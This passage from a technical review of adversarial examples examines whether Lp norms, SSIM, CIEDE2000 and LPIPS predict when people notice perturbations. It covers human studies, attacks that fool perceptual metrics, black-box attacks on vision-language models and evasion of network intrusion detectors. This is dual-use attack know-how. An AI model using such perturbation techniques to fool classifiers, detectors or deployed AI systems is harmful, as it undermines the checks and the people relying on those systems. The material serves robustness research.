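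Digits are unusually easy to alter this way. Most of their pixels are close to black or white, and a budget of 0.3 is about 77 steps on the 0–255 scale, far more than researchers allow for photographs. For photographs, Jacobsen and colleagues give only an example. One perturbation of a picture of a tennis ball has an L2 size of 24.3 and is nearly impossible to see. Another, with an L2 size of 23.2, removes the ball and leaves a strawberry. They acknowledge that the case is ambiguous because both objects were in the original.

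### Comparing with the original

People usually notice that a picture has changed well before they label it differently. Sen and colleagues raised this objection to the labelling experiments in 2019, adding that thumbnails are a poor test of how well people see changes in normal-sized pictures. They directly measured what people notice, using the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change along a given direction that an observer reports seeing.

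Each trial began with an original photograph x₀. The participant pressed the right arrow key to strengthen one perturbation step by step, giving the picture x₀ + a·v, where v is the direction of the change and a is its strength. The left arrow key weakened the change, back to the original if necessary. The participant submitted the picture as soon as it looked different.

The experiment used three photographs (a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels) and ten directions, so each person completed 30 trials. In four more trials, the picture suddenly became noisy at step 20 to check attention. Sen and colleagues analysed only the 42 of 68 participants who stopped within two steps of that point all four times. The results therefore describe careful observers who could look at the original whenever they liked, and most adversarial images would be inspected no more closely than this.

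Two of the ten directions came from standard attacks. In the other eight, Sen and colleagues chose which colour values to change and moved each of them by the same amount a: up if it was below 128 on the 0–255 scale, and down otherwise. This design let them test every Lp norm at once. If s values change by a each, then

‖δ‖p = (s · a^p)^(1/p) = a · s^(1/p).

Changes along two directions with the same s have equal norms when their strengths are equal, for every p above zero. If any of these norms measured visibility, people would notice both changes at the same strength.

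Two changes of the same size under the norms can differ in how noticeable they are. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in an image of a cat, either scattered at random or placed around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered changes at a strength of 62 and the changes around the eyes at 37. In an image of a panda, changing the red value of 288 scattered pixels became noticeable at 57.5, whereas changing all three colour values of 96 scattered pixels, also 288 values, became noticeable at 31. L0, which counts the changed values, stays at 288 however strong the change is, so it cannot explain why people notice a change at one strength and miss it at another.

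Giving each photograph its own budget would not fix this either, because the hypothesis Sen and colleagues tested already lets the threshold differ between photographs. Both of the cat's medians come from the same photograph.

The gaps are much larger when the directions differ in other ways. On the macaw, people noticed a standard adversarial perturbation at a median L2 size of about 1,049. When every colour value moved towards the middle of its range, slightly fading the whole picture, the median was about 4,402. (These figures use the 0–255 scale; on a 0–1 scale they would be about 4.1 and 17.3.) An L2 budget of 2,000 would therefore allow an adversarial pattern that most of these observers could see but exclude a fade that most of them could not. L∞ size was no better a guide to what people noticed. On the cat, a change to a block of 8 by 12 pixels became noticeable at 35 steps, and a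 change to a block of 101 by 101 pixels at 12.

Changing more values did not always make a change easier to see. In the panda picture, people noticed changes to a large central square at a median strength of 6, but noticed changes to the whole picture only at 9.5. Under any Lp norm, the change to the whole picture should have been noticeable at the lower strength. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

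They also asked which measure came closest to matching what people notice. The changes in all the submitted pictures were just noticeable, so a perfect measure would give every version of a photograph the same distance from its original. They scaled the distances so that different measures could be compared, then calculated how much the distances varied under each one. Distances varied least under the L3 norm, which did better than the usual norms, a structural similarity score and distances inside a neural network, but they still varied considerably. Three photographs are weak evidence for preferring p = 3, though one clear counterexample is enough to reject the idea that a single p works for every picture.

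### Judging a picture on its own

Alterations are harder to spot without the original for comparison. Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested people in this situation in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, a paper mainly about training classifiers. They asked 330 people to say whether each of 50 bird photographs had been altered. The alterations had L∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants first saw two examples, one altered at the largest budget and one at the smallest, each with an unaltered picture.

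People almost always missed the faintest alterations, but they noticed most of those at 4/255 and more than 80% of those at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka describe 8/255 as the typical budget in robustness research and conclude that it may produce adversarial examples too noticeable to count as real successes.

Two features of the test probably helped the participants. Each bird appeared five times, once unaltered and once at each budget, so the original was somewhere in the sequence, though unlabelled. Four out of every five pictures were also altered, so a tendency to answer "altered" would have raised a participant's score. But that tendency can't explain the main result, because people would then have answered "altered" for the faintest alterations too.

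The result also agrees roughly with the older experiment on just-noticeable differences. Sen and colleagues' participants noticed one standard adversarial perturbation of the panda image at a median L1 size of 1,068,581, an average change of 4.0 steps for each of the image's 268,203 colour values.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found much lower detection rates in a smaller study. Their paper, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, is about attacks on AI models that answer questions about images. They showed people 25 altered and 25 unaltered pictures in random order and averaged the results over ten groups of viewers. People identified 42% of the altered pictures at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255.

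Zhao and colleagues stress that 58% of the altered pictures passed as unaltered at the larger budget. But people also correctly accepted 98% of the unaltered pictures, so when they called a picture altered, they were right about 95% of the time. The fainter alterations at 8/255 made people less reliable on both kinds of picture. They missed more of the altered ones and correctly accepted fewer of the unaltered ones, 93.1%.

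At the same nominal budget of 8/255, one study found a detection rate above 80% and the other found 27.4%. The studies used different pictures, attacks and proportions of altered images, and they prepared participants differently, so neither rate measures how visible 8/255 perturbations are in general. The two papers do not show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

Zhao and colleagues' other test makes the same point with the budget held fixed. Ten participants each looked at 40 pictures, ten from each of four attack methods, all with a budget of 16/255. The researchers told them that exactly half of the pictures were altered and asked them to pick the 20 that seemed most altered. In fact all 40 were. The table sets the results beside the average sizes of the perturbations in the paper's main comparison. (These sizes are so small that they must be averages per colour value; the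 budget on the same scale is 0.063.)

| Attack method | L1 | L2 | Share of pictures picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 0.054 | 0.057 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 0.059 | 0.060 | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 0.038 | 0.044 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 0.030 | 0.036 | 30% |

Participants had to pick half of the pictures, so the four rates average 50% by design. The rates show which methods were more visible, but not how often an unprompted viewer would notice anything. The 32% for M-Attack-V2 is therefore not comparable with the 42% that people identified when they could answer freely. Methods with the same L∞ budget differed greatly in visibility, partly because some used much less of the budget than others. The L1 and L2 sizes explain only part of the ranking. People picked AnyAttack's perturbations far more often than SSA-CWA's, although AnyAttack's were slightly smaller by both measures.

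With only ten participants, a finding that two methods look equally good is much less secure than a finding that they differ. *SCOOTER* deals with this problem more carefully than any of the experiments on norm-limited images. The usual statistical test looks for a difference, but failing to find one does not prove that altered and real pictures look the same. *SCOOTER* therefore uses an equivalence test, which requires researchers to show that people's average ratings of real and altered pictures lie within 0.2 points of each other, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), before claiming that an attack is imperceptible. Sharif and colleagues' conclusion that an L2 distance of 6 is acceptable rests on the weaker kind of evidence.

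In the *SCOOTER* experiments, 346 people each rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs, one at a time. None of the six attacks passed. The best had an average rating of −0.52, against 0.59 for the real pictures in the same session, and the worst had −1.69 against 1.03. These gaps are more than five times the 0.2-point margin allowed, though the inventors had described their attacks as imperceptible. The attacks recolour or redraw parts of a picture without any limit on pixel distance, so their failure is not evidence about norms, but it does show how high the standard for "imperceptible" is when researchers test it properly.

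The real pictures in the session with the best attack also got unusually low ratings, averaging 0.59, compared with 0.92 to 1.03 in four of the other sessions. These viewers became less sure of unaltered pictures, as did the participants who saw the fainter perturbations in Zhao and colleagues' study.

### Whether a lower budget solves the problem

Sharif and colleagues note that defenders of norms could answer the labelling experiments by proposing a lower threshold. It may be impossible to fool people below that threshold, in which case nearness would be sufficient for similarity. They add that a lower threshold may also stop attacks from finding images that fool the model.

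Budgets in recent work are lower. Sharif and colleagues' L∞ distance of 0.1 is 25.5 steps on the 0–255 scale. The model attacked in *SCOOTER* was trained to resist changes of up to 4/255, the birds in Redgrave and Czajka's test had changes of up to 8/255, and Zhao and colleagues used 16/255 for their main results. The L2 distance of 6 was also large. On a 32-by-32 colour image, a change within an L∞ budget of 16/255 has an L2 distance of at most 3.5. The accuracies of 57% and 36% therefore cannot be applied to a modern test on photographs, and it would be surprising if a change of 8/255 led many people to name a bird differently.

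It is harder to rule out that people notice the changes. Redgrave and Czajka measured the accuracy of classifiers on bird photographs at the same four budgets they used in their tests on people, so their results show how a lower budget would affect classifier accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of one type of network, trained either in the ordinary way or on adversarial examples.

| L∞ budget | Ordinary training | Trained on adversarial examples | People |
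|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 73.7% | 34.6% | – |
| 1/255 | 0.15% | 27.8% | almost always miss it |
| 2/255 | 0.00% | 22.2% | usually miss it |
| 4/255 | 0.00% | 13.4% | notice it more often than not |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 4.6% | notice it over 80% of the time |

A change of 1/255, which people almost always missed, made the ordinary network misclassify nearly every bird. Attacks on this network therefore still work under a lower threshold, and a small budget is enough to show that an undefended classifier fails on imperceptible changes.

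The network trained on adversarial examples was harder to fool. At 1/255 it misclassified only about a fifth of the pictures that it had previously got right, and an attacker had to go to 4/255, where people notice the change more often than not, to make it fail on most of them. Sharif and colleagues had faced the same difficulty in 2018, because they attacked two of the most resistant networks then available. *SCOOTER*, which also used a resistant network, suggests that this choice may have forced the attacks to make more obtrusive changes. Attackers thus make visible changes partly because defences have improved. A test at 8/255 may still be the right way to compare two such defences, but a defence that fails it may have failed only on changes that people would notice.

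Attackers who cannot examine the model also need larger perturbations. Zhao and colleagues report success rates of about 60% against GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, two of OpenAI's commercial models, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Every attack they tried was weak against these models at a limit of 4/255.

A budget can always be set low enough that every change within it is invisible, if only by allowing no change at all. But lowering it also excludes more invisible changes, which a similarity measure was supposed to count as small. For example, an L2 budget low enough to hide the adversarial pattern on Sen and colleagues' macaw also rules out a much larger fade that the median observer could only just see. Tests within that budget don't show how a defence handles the fade. Jacobsen and colleagues found a related problem with labels, since some pairs of digits were much easier to turn into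 each other than others. A single radius that is safe for the easiest pair is stricter than necessary for the rest.

### Small changes that sway a choice

A change may affect what people see in a picture even if nobody would say it altered the picture. Psychologists argued about this for several years before they tested subtle perturbations. In 2019, *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could often anticipate the labels that machines give to adversarial images, including patterns resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* replied that the agreement was weak, that it varied greatly between people and images, and that much of it reflected educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. With better controls, agreement fell almost to chance.

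Many of the images in that dispute were plainly artificial. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested ordinary photographs with small perturbations. In their first experiment, 38 people saw each picture briefly, then chose between its true class and the class the perturbation was meant to suggest. They made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than when the same perturbation was upside down. But the budget was 32/255, and a perturbation that large may cause errors just by covering useful details.

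The later experiments, each with about 390 people, used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and had no time limit. Participants saw two differently perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. In some trials the photograph did not show a cat, so its real content could not favour either answer. If the perturbations had no influence, people would have chosen each version half the time.

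People favoured the version that the neural networks also rated as more cat-like. The bias was small, about 3 to 7 percentage points above chance across the three experiments, and it grew with the perturbation budget. It appeared for every class tested. People also tended to be more biased on images where a separate network, not used to make the perturbations, was more biased.

In one of the three experiments, the control picture carried the same perturbation flipped from left to right, which does not change its size under any Lp norm. People still preferred the picture with the unflipped perturbation by 5 to 7 points. They were forced to choose between two nearly identical pictures, so this does not mean that they would have renamed the object or could have said what was different.

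## What structural and learned similarity scores show about visibility

Lp norms do not depend on where in a picture the changes fall or what the picture shows there. Research on image quality and colour offers scores that do. SSIM compares small patches of two pictures, CIEDE2000 compares their colours, and LPIPS compares a neural network's responses to them. Pictures that are more alike have a higher SSIM score but lower CIEDE2000 and LPIPS scores, because those two are distances. Readers can easily take a good result on any of the three as evidence that nobody would see the change.

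### SSIM: brightness, contrast and structure

Zhou Wang and colleagues published SSIM, the structural similarity index, in 2004. It compares two pictures one small patch at a time. For a patch of the original, let μ be the average brightness and σ the standard deviation, which measures how much the brightness varies within the patch. Let μ′ and σ′ be the same quantities for the altered picture, and let σₓₓ′ be the covariance, which is high when both patches get lighter and darker in the same places. Three ratios compare the patches:

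brightness = (2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)

contrast = (2σσ′ + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)

structure = (σₓₓ′ + C₃) / (σσ′ + C₃)

Each ratio equals 1 when the patches agree. The small constants prevent division by zero. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual choices are C₁ = 0.0001, C₂ = 0.0009 and C₃ = C₂/2. Apart from its constant, the structure ratio is the Pearson correlation between the two patches. SSIM multiplies the three ratios and averages the product over all patches, which gives a score between −1 and 1.

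Unlike a norm, SSIM depends on the original picture as well as the perturbation. If a perturbation randomly moves every value up or down by 8/255, a strongly textured patch (σ = 0.2) scores 0.99, while a perfectly even patch, such as clear sky, scores 0.48. The even patch should score lower, because texture hides noise. But averaging over the whole picture can hide the low score. If a tenth of the picture is sky and the rest is texture, the picture scores 0.94, although a viewer might notice the speckled sky at once.

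SSIM also falls very little when brightness changes. Raising the average of a patch from 0.5 to 0.6 moves every value by about 25 steps on the 0–255 scale, but the score is still 0.98 because contrast and structure don't change. Sen and colleagues' participants noticed a much smaller change, a 9.5-step fade of the whole panda picture.

Wang's team checked SSIM against people's quality ratings of photographs compressed with JPEG and JPEG2000. Those ratings don't establish the SSIM score at which people begin to see a difference.

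Sharif and colleagues tested SSIM on the kinds of pictures for which the norms had measured similarity poorly. The score was 0.89 between pictures of different animals, but only 0.36 between a picture and a slightly shifted or rotated copy. Any cut-off low enough to accept the copy would also accept the different animal. A high SSIM is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike.

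PASS, a score that Andras Rozsa and colleagues proposed in 2016, first warps the altered picture to line up with the original and then calculates their structural similarity. Alignment helps with shifts and rotations, but not with pictures of two different animals that already line up.

### CIEDE2000: differences in colour

Researchers often calculate SSIM on greyscale pictures, which hides changes in colour. CIEDE2000 is an international standard formula for the difference between two colours. It describes each colour by its lightness, its chroma (how vivid it is) and its hue, and combines the differences in all three:

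ΔE = √[ (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R·(ΔC/S_C)·(ΔH/S_H) ].

ΔL, ΔC and ΔH are the differences in lightness, chroma and hue. The three S terms adjust for people seeing differences more easily in some parts of the colour range than in others, and R corrects a mismatch that mainly affects blues. Colour scientists fitted these terms to people's judgements of several thousand pairs of coloured samples. As a rule of thumb, a difference of about 1 is just visible when two uniformly coloured patches lie side by side in good light.

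The ΔE formula can give different values for equal pixel changes. Raising a mid-grey from 128 to 136 gives a ΔE of 2.9, while raising a very dark grey from 16 to 24 gives 2.2. Both changes have an L∞ norm of 8/255.

However, CIEDE2000 compares one pair of colours at a time, so its average over a photograph doesn't reflect how the pixels are arranged. Lightening a whole mid-grey wall by 8 steps gives an average ΔE of about 3. Lightening half of its pixels and darkening the other half by the same amount, in a fine checkerboard, gives about the same average, but the checkerboard may blend into even grey at a normal viewing distance. The rule of thumb for large patches therefore doesn't carry over to perturbations, which usually vary from pixel to pixel.

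### LPIPS: distances inside a neural network

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses an image classifier as a measuring instrument. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, set out a simple version of the calculation:

1. Run both pictures through the same classifier, usually AlexNet, an early image network. Each layer of the network produces a grid, and each position in the grid holds a list of activations, numbers that respond to features such as edges and textures.
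2. Scale every list to length 1, so that only the relative strengths of the features count.
3. Divide each layer's numbers by the square root of its number of grid positions, so that layers with large grids don't dominate.
4. Join everything into one long list, φ(x), and take the Euclidean distance between the lists for the two pictures: d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. LPIPS scales a network's activation vectors to length 1 before comparing them, so it is related to cosine similarity, but applied to activations instead of pixels.

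Zhang's original version doesn't take the final square root, and it gives every feature a learned weight. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes how these weights are fitted. The training data come from BAPPS, a collection of human judgements in which each person saw a reference picture and two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the reference. The distortions include noise, blur and the output of programs that sharpen, enlarge or colour pictures. A small extra network predicts the choice from the two LPIPS distances, and training adjusts the weights so that the predictions match people's choices as closely as possible.

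Zhang's team fitted the weights to people's judgments of which of two pictures was closer to a reference picture. A score can rank pictures correctly without having a particular value at which a change becomes visible. The team also ran a separate test in which people said whether two pictures were the same, but did not use it to fit the weights.

LPIPS distances also depend on the version of the metric. Laidlaw and colleagues' formula takes a square root, so a distance of 0.5 becomes 0.25 without it, and learned weights can change the value further. They also found that AlexNet tends to give distances about twice as large as those from ResNet-50. A cut-off such as "LPIPS below 0.1" therefore has no fixed meaning unless the paper names the formula and the network.

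### The case for learned scores

On average, LPIPS agrees with people's judgments of similarity better than the older measures L2 (Euclidean distance) and SSIM do. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) reports results for 36,344 BAPPS comparisons. LPIPS scored 69.8% for agreement with people's choices, against 63.2% for L2 and 63.1% for SSIM. Viewers often disagreed with each other, so no measure could reach 100%. On the 12,227 comparisons where all the viewers agreed, LPIPS matched them 92.4% of the time, L2 79.7% and SSIM 80.8%. SSIM's lead over L2 on these comparisons was small, so a more elaborate formula is not necessarily closer to human vision.

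Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS on adversarial examples. They showed people a photograph for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then another photograph for one second, and asked whether the two photographs were the same. The pairs came from seven attacks, each at three budgets, and included changes to pixel values, colours and shapes. The team collected about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs. When both photographs were identical, people answered "different" 4.1% of the time.

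The average LPIPS distance for an attack correlated with the share of its pictures that people called different (r = 0.94). Even distances from an untrained network followed people's answers better than L2 did. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used LPIPS instead of a norm in the usual definition of an adversarial example, counting a change as small if the LPIPS distance d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

An LPIPS limit is useful for training. A classifier trained on changes within such a limit correctly classified 32.5% of pictures under all of five other kinds of attack, including L2 and L∞ attacks. Classifiers trained on L2 and L∞ attacks scored 12.3% and 0.5%. LPIPS gives similar distances to very different kinds of change, so one limit can cover them all, whereas an L2 limit wide enough for a recolouring would also allow very heavy pixel noise. LPIPS can be useful in this way even if it doesn't mark the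 exact point at which people notice a change.

Visibility also increased gradually in the experiment. For L∞ attacks, people called 7% of pairs different at 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. These figures don't justify a single threshold between invisible and visible. Redgrave and Czajka, and Zhao and colleagues, found very different detection rates at 8/255, and the 39% falls between them.

### Why agreement on average fails under attack

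The correlation of 0.94 describes averages for whole attacks. A score can rank seven attacks well and still misjudge many individual pictures, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. They don't cancel out when an attacker searches for a picture that fools a classifier, because a given LPIPS limit allows larger changes where LPIPS underestimates them. The search therefore tends to find those underestimates, even if the attacker isn't trying to make the change visible.

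Laidlaw and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They built two attacks, PPGD and LPA, that stay within an LPIPS limit, and LPA is much stronger. The table shows the share of altered pictures that people called different from the original and the share of attacks that fooled a classifier trained to resist them.

| LPIPS limit | PPGD: people noticed | PPGD: fooled the classifier | LPA: people noticed | LPA: fooled the classifier |
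|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | 47.9% | 14% | 76.5% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 68.6% | 27% | 98.4% |
| 1 | 25% | 91.8% | 45% | 100% |

At every limit, the stronger attack was also more visible. At 0.5, people noticed three times as many of LPA's changes as of PPGD's. Part of the gap may arise because these figures are upper limits, and PPGD may have stayed further below them. Either way, an LPIPS limit of 0.5 does not establish whether people will notice a change. Laidlaw and colleagues describe LPA as imperceptible when it defeats their best classifier at this limit. That description is hard to reconcile with a detection rate of 27%, more than six times the rate for identical pictures.

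Sen and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, although they did not attack the score. Both SSIM and distance inside a deep network varied at the point where people noticed a change, and they advise against using either measure to define a small change.

### Small changes that mislead the score

LPIPS can also give a large distance to a change that people can hardly see. It compares the activations of an image classifier, which small perturbations can change drastically.

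Ghildyal and Liu measured this weakness on the 12,227 comparisons with a unanimous human verdict. They took whichever distorted picture a score rated closer to the reference and added a perturbation designed to reverse the score's ranking. No colour value could move by more than about 4 steps out of 255. The table shows how often each score agreed with people to begin with, and how often it both agreed and kept its ranking under attack. (DISTS is another learned score, which compares structure and texture, and VGG is an image classifier that can take AlexNet's place in LPIPS.)

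| Score | Agreed with people | Agreed and kept its ranking |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 60.5% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 37.5% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4% | 20.4% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 89.8% | 10.5% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 72.4% |

LPIPS agreed best with people on untouched pictures when it used AlexNet, and did worst under attack when it used VGG. With either network, it kept its correct rankings under attack far less often than Euclidean distance did. DISTS shows that a metric can agree well with people without this weakness. It nearly matched LPIPS on untouched pictures and was the most stable of the five metrics under attack.

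Ghildyal and Liu judged the perturbations invisible by eye and did not test other viewers. Their judgment is plausible for changes of 4 steps, given the 11% detection rate in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment. It is less certain for their single-pixel attack, which reversed 82% of the rankings that LPIPS with AlexNet had gotten right. The pictures were only 64 by 64 pixels, so viewers might well notice one bright dot.

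Attackers can sometimes mislead a score without access to it. Ghildyal and Liu also made perturbations against LPIPS with AlexNet and tried them on other scores. The strongest version reversed 43% of the correct rankings by LPIPS with VGG, 33% of those by DISTS, 26% of those by SSIM and 12% of those by L2. Reporting a second learned score is thus a useful check, but the two scores may share some errors.

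### What R-LPIPS changes

R-LPIPS is Ghazanfari and colleagues' attempt to repair LPIPS. It keeps the same formula and the same human judgements but changes the training. At each step, an attack adds a small perturbation to one of the distorted pictures, chosen to make the prediction of people's choice as wrong as possible, and the weights then adjust to reduce the error. In symbols, training looks for the weights w, and the settings θ of the small prediction network, that solve

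min over w, θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss[ g(d(x, x₀ + δ), d(x, x₁)), h ],

where x is the reference, x₀ and x₁ are the distorted pictures, d is the weighted LPIPS distance, g is the prediction network and h is the human choice.

On BAPPS, R-LPIPS withstands attack modestly better than LPIPS. Averaged equally over the six groups of distortions, LPIPS agreed with people 69.8% of the time, and an attack on one picture with a budget of 8/255 reduced this to 59.9%. R-LPIPS scored 69.2% without the attack and 62.4% with it, so it recovered about a quarter of the loss. On recoloured pictures, it did slightly worse than LPIPS under this attack.

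The difference looks far larger in a test by Ghazanfari and colleagues, who altered photographs by up to 0.05 per colour value to make LPIPS as large as possible. Nearly all the altered photographs had an LPIPS above 0.5, but their R-LPIPS distances stayed very small. They count this as a success for R-LPIPS because, they say, a change of 0.05 is nearly imperceptible and people can see changes with an LPIPS above 0.5.

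Both grounds are weak. A change of 0.05 is nearly 13 steps out of 255, and people in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment already noticed 39% of L∞ changes at 8 steps. The threshold of 0.5 also comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, whose results did not show a sharp threshold there. Their formula takes a square root and has no learned weights, while the LPIPS formula in *R-LPIPS* has weights and no square root.

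A score that is less sensitive to small changes will raise fewer false alarms, but it may also give a low distance to a change people can see. A test by Ghazanfari and colleagues may be an example. They took classifiers trained on changes limited by LPIPS and attacked them with changes limited by R-LPIPS, keeping the limit at 0.5. The best classifier's accuracy against the stronger type of attack fell from 9.8% to 0.2%. They take this as evidence that R-LPIPS makes attacks stronger, and say that the changes are invisible. But if R-LPIPS gives smaller distances than LPIPS to the same changes, a limit of 0.5 allows larger changes, and the paper reports no test of whether people can see them.

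### How recent papers report their scores

Some recent papers report these scores without claiming that the changes to their images are imperceptible. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) present 216,000 adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated images. They report LPIPS and SSIM at three L∞ budgets, and state that a lower LPIPS supports a claim of lower measured distortion but not a claim that the changes are imperceptible.

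Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, compare the similarity scores of their attacked pictures with those of pictures changed by everyday image operations. Their attack alters a picture so that an AI model gives the same answer to a question about it but with misleading confidence. For comparison, they re-saved the original pictures as high-quality JPEG files, and separately cropped them by two pixels and stretched them back to full size.

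| Change | Average LPIPS | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| RAID, 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| RAID, 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| RAID, 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues' attack, 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| JPEG re-encoding | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Two-pixel crop | 0.074 | 0.696 |

An LPIPS of 0.067 is about the same as that of a two-pixel crop and eleven times that of a careful JPEG re-encoding. These comparisons give readers some idea of scale, since the number alone means little to most of them. They also expose a weakness of SSIM. By SSIM, the crop is a much bigger change than the attack, and only RAID's two larger budgets produce scores even slightly lower than the crop's. But few people would notice the crop without switching back and forth between the versions, because it only shifts the picture's contents a little. That shift lowers its SSIM score because the patches no longer line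 up.

The attack and the crop have close LPIPS values, but that doesn't show that the attack is as hard to see as the crop. The crop shifts the picture slightly, while the attack adds a faint pattern of noise, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not ask viewers to compare them. They write that the changes to some pictures are perceptible on close inspection, and they do not claim that the attack is invisible.

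Some pictures score much worse than these averages. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested four models on three sets of questions, and the highest LPIPS for each combination of model and question set was between 0.226 and 0.385, several times the overall average. In RAID, the standard deviation of LPIPS at 8/255 is 0.07, nearly as large as the average of 0.09. The highest scores can matter more than the average because one conspicuous picture is enough to make an observer who inspects many of them suspicious.

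Shirian and colleagues use LPIPS and DISTS to compare their capped and uncapped L1 attacks. For one attack on ImageNet photographs, a cap of 4/255 reduced median LPIPS by 68% and median DISTS by 62%. For another attack, a cap of 8/255 reduced them by 38% and 33%. The scores also fell on the photographs where both the capped and uncapped forms had succeeded.

They conclude that the caps reduce measured distortion, but state that this does not establish human imperceptibility. A 68% fall could make an obvious change faint, a faint change invisible, or an already invisible change smaller. Finding out which would require showing the pictures to people.

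## Why a nearby input can look different to a classifier or a detector

A classifier turns its input into a score, and a perturbation that nobody can see may still change that score a lot. The change depends on the direction of the perturbation as well as its size, and a norm measures only the size.

### Many tiny changes that add up

The weighted-sum classifier that showed how norms permit proof also shows how tiny changes add up. With w as the list of weights and b as a constant, this linear classifier calculates

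score = w·x + b.

With 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score can shift by at most ε‖w‖₁ = 0.96, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. A perturbation within this limit could therefore change the classification of an image with a score of 0.5.

The shift reaches this limit when every entry of δ has size ε and a sign that moves the score in the same direction. Each colour value then contributes about 0.0003 to the shift, but the 3,072 contributions together are enough to change the label.

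Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each value goes up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.017 (the standard deviation, ε‖w‖₂). The random and aligned perturbations have identical L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms, but the aligned one moves the score about 55 times as far.

That factor of 55 is √3,072, so it shrinks when the input has fewer values. With equal weights, the 42 features that Zaro allowed an attacker to alter would give a factor of only 6.5. Tiny changes therefore add up less in an intrusion detector that uses a few dozen features, although a single feature with a large weight can still shift its score considerably.

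### How far away the boundary is

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier's answer changes. For the linear classifier, the distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂ in L2 and |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁ in L∞. The image with a score of 0.5 is 0.90 from the boundary in L2 and about 4/255 in L∞. An image with a score of 2 is four times as far away by either measure, so a perturbation that changes one image's label may not change the other's.

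A neural network has no single set of weights from input to score. Close to a given input, its gradient ∇F(x), which lists how fast the score changes with each value, does the same job:

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + ∇F(x)·δ.

The gradient varies between inputs, so a linear approximation based on the gradient at one input can fail further away. For example, if the score is 1 − x² for a single number x, the gradient at x = 0 is zero. The approximation there is constant, but the actual score falls to zero, the decision boundary, at x = 1.

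In *MANDA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues give an example from network traffic in which larger perturbations did less damage. They trained a small neural network to separate denial-of-service attacks from normal traffic in NSL-KDD, a standard dataset, and it classified 90.6% of the test records correctly. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced accuracy to 0% with a mean L2 distance of 0.96 when it could alter any feature. When it could alter only some features, each by at most 10% of its range, the mean distance rose to 1.67 but accuracy fell only to 34.5%. The restrictions probably ruled out the directions in which the classifier's score changes fastest.

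Distance from the boundary can also vary between kinds of traffic. In *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN*, Zolbayar, Weisman and colleagues (2022) altered malicious flows from CICIDS2017, another standard dataset, so that a neural network would classify them as benign. With L2 changes below 0.1, nearly all port scans and denial-of-service flows evaded detection, but only 5% of botnet flows did. Zolbayar and colleagues attribute the botnet result mainly to the small number of botnet examples. That explanation is incomplete, because infiltration flows were even rarer and nearly all of them evaded detection.

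Decision trees need separate treatment because their output changes in jumps. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a conversation lasted more than two seconds. Its output stays constant between the cut-offs, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Extending a conversation from 1.99 to 2.01 seconds might change the output, while extending it from 3 seconds to 3,000 might not.

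A decision tree with a flat score can still be fooled, since adversarial examples made against one model often fool another. The evidence on how often this happens with trees is mixed. Wang and colleagues tested examples made against their neural network on other classifiers. A decision tree's accuracy fell only from 84% to 77%, while a support vector machine's fell from 89% to 24%. But when Zolbayar and colleagues tested their adversarial flows on a decision tree trained on the same dataset, 67% fooled it.

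### Distance to the original and distance to a population

A researcher who measures a perturbation has both x and x′, but an adversarial-input detector receives only x′, so it cannot calculate ‖x′ − x‖. It can only compare x′ with what it has learned about a population of other inputs.

Mahalanobis distance is a standard way to measure how unusual an input is within a population. If μ is the population's average and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, then

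D_M(x′) = √[ (x′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − μ) ].

The formula divides a deviation by the amount of variation that is normal in its direction. Suppose two features, such as rescaled counts of packets and bytes, each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.99. They usually rise and fall together, so the variance is 1.99 in that direction but only 0.01 in the direction where one rises as the other falls.

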